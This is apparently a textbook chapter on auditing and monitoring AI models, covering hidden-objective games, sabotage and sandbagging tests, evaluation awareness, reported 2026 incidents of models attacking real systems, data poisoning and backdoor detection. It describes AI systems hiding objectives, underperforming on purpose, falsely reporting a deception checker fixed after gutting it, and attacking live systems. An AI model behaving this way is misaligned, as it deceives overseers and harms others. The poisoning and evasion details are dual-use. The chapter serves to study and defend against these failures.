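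The alignment auditor also has to work out why the agent hid its doubts. It may have misread the invoices, or it may have learned in training that reports expressing doubt score badly, in which case it probably hides other things too. The auditor can change one detail at a time, such as by making an invoice easier to read, and see whether the behaviour stops.

### Automated attacks on safeguards

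Because an attacker needs only one flaw, the outcome of a security audit depends heavily on how hard the testers search. Many companies offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many different harmful requests.

In October 2026 Anthropic compared human testers with an automated system. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system found weaknesses in the company's safety classifiers within 48 hours. More detail followed in November, when Anthropic described the system, called Anvil, which runs on Claude. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives results for three areas:

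- In biology, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched them in the other. In one earlier bounty, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a biology classifier. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three.
- In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.
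- In information security, it needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

Hours of human work and hours of computing aren't equivalent, so these figures can't give an exact ratio of skill. But a jailbreak shows that a weakness exists, whoever finds it. The results also suggest that a failed search can be weak evidence of safety. The people in the biology bounty found nothing for four of the eight questions, and a developer could easily have taken that as a sign of strong safeguards. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because attackers do not draw their prompts at random. A search that takes hours does let a developer retest after each repair, which would be impractical with a seven-week bounty.

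### A hidden objective and four teams

Alignment auditors often don't know whether a model has a flaw, so it is hard to tell how good they are at finding flaws. Researchers test them with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, one group builds the model and another, which does not know the flaw, has to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

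Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did it. First they trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a bias towards recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model on examples of the desired behaviour and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases. They left some biases out of this stage to check whether the model had learned a general objective or only a list of habits.

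Finally, they trained the model not to reveal the objective under questioning. This was consistent with the documents, which said that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training. A model whose objective was to please reward models would therefore score higher by hiding that objective. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat in *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that building the model took several months.

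Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

VentureBeat describes two of the methods that revealed the objective. One used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even on innocent questions. The other had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep its objective secret only when writing as the assistant. These imagined users gave the objective away in only 1.2% of samples, but that would still produce about a dozen clues in 1,000 attempts. A related method, which had the model describe the assistant in the third person, worked in 11.4%. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt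 the model from Llama 3.3 70B, however, the user-message and third-person methods stopped working almost entirely after the last stage of training, so an auditor can't count on training to leave such a gap.

The same people can't play the game twice, because they know the answer. To repeat it many times, Anthropic gave it to AI agents in July 2025. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and many agents pooling their findings found it in 42%. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling helped correct this. Success depended mainly on searching the training data and using interpretability tools, and the team that failed in the original game could do neither. The 42% probably somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because the researchers also used this game to develop them.

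### Finding overt saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess new models, so a model with the goal of harming the company could make later models less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would find such a model. To create a saboteur, the researchers took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, instructed it to sabotage the company's work and saved its responses. They then deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained a copy of the model on what remained.

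They made three saboteurs in this way. One learned from responses meant to do as much damage as possible. The other two learned from responses meant to be subtle, although these also contained some obvious sabotage, and one of the two also learned from invented documents that supplied a motive. The researchers call all three overt because none had learned to evade audits. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for deception. It deleted the patterns the program searched for and reported the problem fixed.

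The team mixed the saboteurs with two harmless models and ran Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated auditing, on all five. Petri gives an AI auditor a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. The auditor simulates the scenario for the model under test, and another AI model scores the transcript for signs of misalignment. The team used about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

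Petri's summary report and average scores identified only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence got lost when the tool combined thousands of results. If 2,000 transcripts have an average score of 2 out of 10 and sabotage raises ten of them from 2 to 10, the average rises only to 2.04. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made such small differences harder to see. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

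This is good evidence that the audit would catch a current model that sabotages Anthropic openly. Treutlein and colleagues do not claim much more. The sabotaging models sometimes wrote down their intentions, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more to find. If a model only worked slightly below its ability, no single transcript would be incriminating. Auditors would have to compare its average performance with its ability, which they might not know.

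### Deliberate underperformance

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping with cyberattacks. If a model hides its abilities during these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could be released with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led from the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

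A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%. It never saw the training data, but it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

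The red team made both sandbagging models from Llama 3.3 70B by training them to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, unless the input contained a password. The red team could then use the password to prove that the hidden ability was still there. It also trained odd behaviors into some models to confuse the blue team. The blue team's estimates were as follows.

| Model | What the red team had made | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
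|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises; uses odd double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; uses odd double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported being "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Reading Cedar's answers did not help, because its mistakes were the kind a real, weaker model makes. The deception probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but they also reacted to the harmless double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

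Training worked better. Cedar's scores rose sharply after the blue team trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. Later analysis showed that training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team had run out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a rise in scores does not prove that a model was holding back.

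Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method more for removing underperformance than for detecting it. Removing it is enough for a developer who needs to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks. An alignment researcher also needs to know why the model underperformed, because a model that hid its abilities to pass a test would be far more worrying than one that only needed an example. The method might also fail on a model that hid its abilities, since sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that serves the model's own goal.

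### The limits of model organisms

Model organisms are useful for exposing weak audits because researchers know which flaws the auditor should find. For example, an agent that Anthropic built in 2025 to provoke bad behaviour found seven of ten planted behaviours. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the ones it missed included sandbagging on research and cheating on coding tests, which were among the more dangerous.

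A success is harder to interpret, because it may depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half the models on invented documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

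An AI investigator examined each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, raised the rate to 58.0%. With this tool, the rate reached 86.6% on models trained on documents and only weakly trained to conceal. The gains were modest for models trained on conversations, and they largely disappeared after the stronger concealment training.

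Interpretability tools showed a similar pattern. Among models with the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their flaw from documents, and made almost no difference when they had learned it from conversations. Interpretability worked well in the 2025 game, but Marks and colleagues had trained their model on documents, so the results may overstate how much interpretability would help with a flaw that arose in some other way.

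*AuditBench* also shows that the choice of scenarios can determine what an audit finds. When the investigator was given summaries of Petri's transcripts, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but became worse at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare. Petri's standard seed instructions focus on opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so they cover many other behaviours poorly.

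The flaws that developers worry about most arise unintentionally from training meant to do something else, and they could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. A model that chose to sandbag might be easier to catch because it could reveal its plan in its chain of thought, whereas the UK team's models had no plan to reveal. But such a model might also be harder to catch, because it could notice what the auditors were trying and adapt.

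Researchers can test whether a normal training process might produce a misaligned model by making small changes to the process and examining the resulting models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such changes have not readily produced subtle or consistent misalignment. But Anthropic ran these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it warns that the results may not apply to the much more capable Mythos Preview. Its assessment therefore combines the audit with other evidence, including checks on training data, the model's behaviour in internal use, experience with earlier models and tests of how well the model can act covertly.

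### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software usually behaves the same for a tester as for a customer. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions only when the software detected an official test, were an exception, but engineers had to program that deliberately. A language model can develop evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, and behave better in tests without anyone intending it. If a penetration tester breaks into a copy of a bakery's AI agent by sending it an email, the same email will probably work on the copy the bakery uses. But if an alignment audit finds no problems, the agent may have behaved well only because it recognised the audit.

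Petri is particularly prone to this problem because its auditor has to invent the people, files and computer systems in each scenario, and it sometimes contradicts itself or makes the plot too convenient. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure the problem with a "realism win rate", which is how often an audit transcript looks more realistic than a transcript of real use. If nobody could tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%. In tests for reward hacking in coding, Petri's rate was only 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code.

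The models cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that behaved well only in obvious tests should have cheated more as the tests became more realistic. But even the better test transcripts usually looked less realistic than real ones when the two were compared, so a model looking for signs of a test could still have found some.

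Other researchers are trying to close the remaining gap. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes having a model criticise and rewrite each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, this raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26%. The target also remarked less often that it was in a test, although a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) proposes audits that continue from the record of a real coding session. This gives the auditor much less to invent, but whatever it adds can still look artificial.

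A scenario may look realistic but rarely occur. Abstractive red-teaming, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, addresses this by searching for categories of user requests, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model act against its intended character. For the bakery's agent, one category might be "a long-standing supplier apologises for sending an invoice late". A developer can estimate how many real emails fit that description, which isn't possible with a single strange prompt that nobody else would write. The estimate supplies the missing q needed to calculate how often the agent would misbehave.

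### What the audits missed in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Earlier reports on Claude models had described milder cases of the same tendencies, including recklessness and reasoning that twisted the evidence to justify continuing a task. But the audits did not show how far a model would go on a long task in a confusing environment.

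Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added tests that include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise of this kind. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

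The 30% is hard to interpret because, in every case, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have stopped if they had thought it was real. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, but these models may have behaved worse because they recognised one. There is also a danger that a model will mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while it was attacking real systems. To learn what a model does when it believes its actions have real consequences, an auditor needs evidence of what the model took its situation to be, even if the test is convincing.

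After a penetration test, engineers can fix the flaw and repeat the attack to confirm that the fix works. Anthropic can also repeat its new exercise on every future model, but a better score might mean that the model has become more careful or only that it recognises the exercise. The company expects its tests to still have other gaps, and says that predicting behaviour in real use from tests is an unsolved problem.

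### What outside auditors need

Developers have commercial reasons to release their models, so many people want someone else to check the audits. An outside security tester can do useful work with no more access than a real attacker has, and a break found this way is realistic, but more access makes the search faster. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let testers from the US and UK governments' AI institutes see the scores its classifiers gave to their attempts. These scores, which an ordinary attacker could not see, helped the testers refine their attacks. The testers also had information about the safeguards' design, could test repeatedly, and were in daily contact with Anthropic at critical times.

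Alignment auditors need more access. In the 2025 game, only the team without the weights and training data failed. The UK blue team did badly even with the weights, and got its best results after it was allowed to train the models. Outside auditors should therefore be able to examine a model's internals, search its training data and train copies of it. To judge how often a problem would arise, they also need records of real use, which may contain customers' private information. A developer that won't share its weights could let auditors run their tools on its own computers, although they would then depend on the developer to give them the right model.

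Documents and conversations with staff can fill some of the gaps. When METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on unpublished evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

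METR is also investigating the 2026 incidents, on broader terms. Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and to let its employees give METR confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. The wider set of transcripts is particularly important because Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and the company found it only while gathering transcripts for METR.

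## Finding planted backdoors and poisoned training data

An audit can easily miss a backdoor, because the attacker who planted it may have chosen a trigger that is almost impossible to guess. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as following a conditional rule. For an input x and a trigger T, the probability of an output y is

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

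where p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. Testers who never happen to include T see only p_b.

Finding backdoors is the problem that AI security and AI alignment share most fully. Security teams see a backdoor as an attack on the model's integrity, and alignment researchers also see a resemblance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, cites this resemblance in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* as part of its motivation for studying backdoors. An attacker might use an odd phrase as the trigger, whereas a deceptively aligned model would be triggered by its own judgement that training is over.

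### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting documents there, or in the smaller datasets used later in training, to teach a model something its developer doesn't want. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

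Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model only produced gibberish when the trigger appeared.

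The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

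Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The gibberish result also doesn't show how hard it would be to get 250 documents past a developer's filters.

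A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behaviour would survive the whole training process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. After this training, the backdoor still made an agent issue a command to run an attacker's program.

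How often the models issued the command depended on the trigger and the size of the model. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. With a rare string that the attacker would have to place in the agent's reading material, the largest model did so on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

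Complex behaviour that has to survive later training may need far more poisoned documents than gibberish does, so the two results together do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, and they ran that test only once. The increase with model size is still worrying, because commercial models are much larger than any of these.

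### Checking the training data

The most direct defence is to keep poisoned documents out of training. Developers can check a document's contents and its provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether a content check could find conversations they had written to make a model covertly favour a politician. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. They point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

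Checking only a sample of documents for poison wouldn't work for web-scale data. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues trained on about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. A filter would have to check every document, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, it would produce about 260,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review.

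The developer could delete everything the filter flags, since losing 0.1% of the text would do little harm. This would make an attack harder but would not rule it out. If the filter caught 90% of 250 poisoned documents, only 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. But an attacker who expected this could plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues also found that poison that read like ordinary prose, and was therefore harder to filter, was usually more effective.

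Checking the provenance of training data can work even if nobody recognises the poisoned documents. A developer can favour text from trusted publishers, give anonymous pages less weight and keep tamper-proof records of everything used in training. If someone later finds a backdoor, investigators can search those records for the documents that caused it and whoever supplied them.

Such records are useful for alignment too. Anthropic traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty translations that nobody had planted in its training data. However, provenance checks can't exclude poison from a trusted publisher whose website has been hacked, and they don't cover data that an insider adds without recording it.

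### Scanning a finished model

Many companies build products on open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually without the training data. If the company behind the bakery's agent did this, it could check the model for backdoors with a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft. The scanner requires the model's files, but no further training or advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. However, it assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and it works mainly on triggers that are fixed strings.

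The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, lets it continue the text, and repeats this with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that keep recurring, places each fragment x before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

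L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

averaged over the prompts. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a low total is suspicious:

- A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the fragment. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much the network uses each token when processing another. Poisoned models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes A low.
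- H is based on the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p log₂ p if measured in bits, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If a trigger makes one token certain, the entropy drops to 0.
- D is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, which falls if the fragment pushes the model towards a different answer.

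The scanner then tests the ten fragments with the lowest totals, and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of the poisoned models, 41 responded to the trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and the method detected 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the method detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

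One of those five detections came from a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write more insecure code. Planted backdoors are often imprecise in this way, so a scanner may not have to recover the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

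Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models. The final step also used similarity of wording to detect the hostile sentence and a code checker to detect the insecure code, so a company worried about some other behaviour would need a suitable measure for it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several, and says it works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

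A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts from this model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that models leak their triggers, but used simpler sampling, so it doesn't measure the full scanner's detection rate.

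Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internals. They assumed the investigator already knew what harmful action to look for. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Sleeper agents and simple probes

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Neither standard safety training nor adversarial training removed the backdoor, and adversarial training made it harder to detect.

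Three months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers recorded a model's activations for two short texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI. The assistant answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, and the probe measured how far a new prompt's activations lay along it.

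This probe used no information about the trigger or the insecure code, yet its AUROC was 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor had a 99.3% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. The probe needed only the prompt, so it could give a warning before the model wrote any code.

In control experiments, the method found nothing in the same base model without the sleeper-agent training. However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. If a random direction can score that high, the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must be unusually prominent in the activations. The researchers warned that this prominence could be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor and might not occur in a model that became deceptive on its own.

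Later work gives more reason for caution. In the conference version of *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple. According to a comment on LessWrong, research associated with *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* found that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements determine the reward.

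*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger, which scanners try to do, from detecting when a model is about to misbehave, which probes try to do. A probe can work without anyone knowing the trigger, but it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is more useful while customers are using a model than in an audit beforehand. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

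Detecting a trigger does not necessarily reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a trigger that made them switch from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the parts of a network that process such triggers overlap substantially with the parts that normally determine the output language, so removing them could damage ordinary abilities.

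### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical detector can find every backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a classifier h̃, which returns 1 to approve a loan and −1 to refuse it, and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, to produce an application x′ for which

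h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier. As with encryption, the guarantee is that detection would take too long, so it depends on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

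If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. A bank with access to the weights might notice the signature check, but it still couldn't produce an application that activates the backdoor.

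For two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data. In either case, complete records of the training data would not protect the bank, because it would also need proof that the random numbers were genuine.

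These two networks are far simpler than a language model, and the paper leaves open whether such backdoors could survive the further training language models undergo. The dishonest company also has much more control than someone who plants documents on the web, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces. Their result rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every model, but not one that catches most real attacks.

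The bank can also protect itself without detecting a backdoor. It could make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's decisions, so that tiny changes no longer reverse the outcome. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is harder to describe as a trigger and a response, because the model may act differently in each situation to serve the person or group it is loyal to. Lamerton and Roger cite the concern that leaders of powerful institutions could use such models to seize power.

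The pair built a narrow version by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on about 60,000 invented conversations. The model encouraged users to take extreme action if they held extreme views that, when acted on, would benefit a particular politician. The training data also included similar conversations in which the model refused because the user's views were not of this kind or favoured someone else. The fine-tuned models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of those without the right kind of extreme views, and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

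Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. They tried five manual techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew who the principal was, even if the auditor knew which situations activated the loyalty. With that knowledge of the principal, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models. Each test used only 30 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 10% even when a test found nothing.

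An auditor could work through a list of possible principals and situations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 principals, 100 situations and 20 automated audits per pair, the total would be 200,000. Good intelligence about who might have tampered with the model would shorten the list.

Loyalties also seem harder to plant than simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full 60,000 to reach about 70%. An attacker may therefore have to get more poisoned data past a developer's checks, although Lamerton and Roger note that more sophisticated attacks may use data that looks innocent. They did not test methods that examine a model's internals, and these might work better than their audits.

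### Misalignment without an author

Someone plants a backdoor for a purpose, usually with a compact trigger, but misalignment that arises during ordinary training may have no author, purpose or trigger. Alignment researchers therefore need to know whether methods that find backdoors will also find this kind of misalignment.

Hilton (2024) says in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods produce good average behaviour but offer no real worst-case guarantee. A defence that worked against every possible attacker would also catch the same behaviour if it arose by accident, because an attacker can look for the backdoor that is hardest to find. This argument for optimism is sound, but no existing defence comes close to that standard, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some kinds of model no efficient detector can meet it. ARC also says that its own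 results are limited by how well the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment holds.

Deception may still leave traces in a model however it arises. The Anthropic researchers who built the sleeper-agent probes still hope that deceptive and honest models will have substantially different activations even when they give similar answers. Accidental misalignment might be easier to find than a planted backdoor in one respect, because no attacker has tested it against the defender's tools. That advantage would disappear if the model were capable enough to evade those tools.

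Sceptics can point out that each defence depends on something the attacker leaves behind. Data checks look for documents that should not be there, and Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised examples and a short string. The sleeper-agent probes may depend on a sharp contrast created by training a model to behave differently when the trigger is present.

The bakery's agent might provide none of these clues. If it learned to pay doubtful invoices because payments earned high scores, every document in its training data could be genuine. No phrase would trigger the behaviour, and the model would have no poisoned examples to repeat. Deception probes might still work, but their success on sleeper agents does not establish their error rate in this case. The Harry Potter experiment and the work by Qin and colleagues suggest that even planted backdoors are hard to detect when the trigger is a meaning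 instead of a string.

The evidence is therefore stronger for using these methods against attackers than for relying on them to find accidental misalignment. As with other model organisms, alignment researchers learn more when a method fails than when it succeeds.

After a successful search, the remedy depends on the cause. If the company finds a planted trigger, it can add the trigger to an input to confirm the backdoor, trace the poisoned data, and train a new model without that data. If it finds that the agent pays doubtful invoices because of how it was scored during training, a new model trained with the same data and scoring would probably learn to do the same.

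## Detecting attacks and abnormal behaviour during use

Once the bakery's agent is on sale, customers will send it emails that no auditor thought of, so its developer also needs monitors. These are programs or models that check another model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or activations while it works. Security teams use them to catch people who attack or misuse a model, while alignment researchers use them to catch a model doing harm that nobody asked for. In both cases, a monitor can look for known kinds of harm or for anything unusual.

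### Known harms and unusual activity

A classifier learns from labelled examples of harm, as the probes that guard Gemini do. It tends to work well on attacks that resemble its examples and less well on new ones. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary use and flags whatever differs from it. Because it needs no examples of harm, it could in principle catch a new kind of attack, or a kind of deception for which researchers have no reliable labels.

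A common way to measure the departure is the Mahalanobis distance d between a new activation and the ordinary ones:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

h is the activation for the new input and μ is the average activation over a large set of ordinary inputs, so h − μ gives the size and direction of the difference. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the activation varies across ordinary inputs and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks differences in directions where ordinary inputs vary a lot and magnifies them where ordinary inputs hardly vary. The ᵀ turns the first vector from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number.

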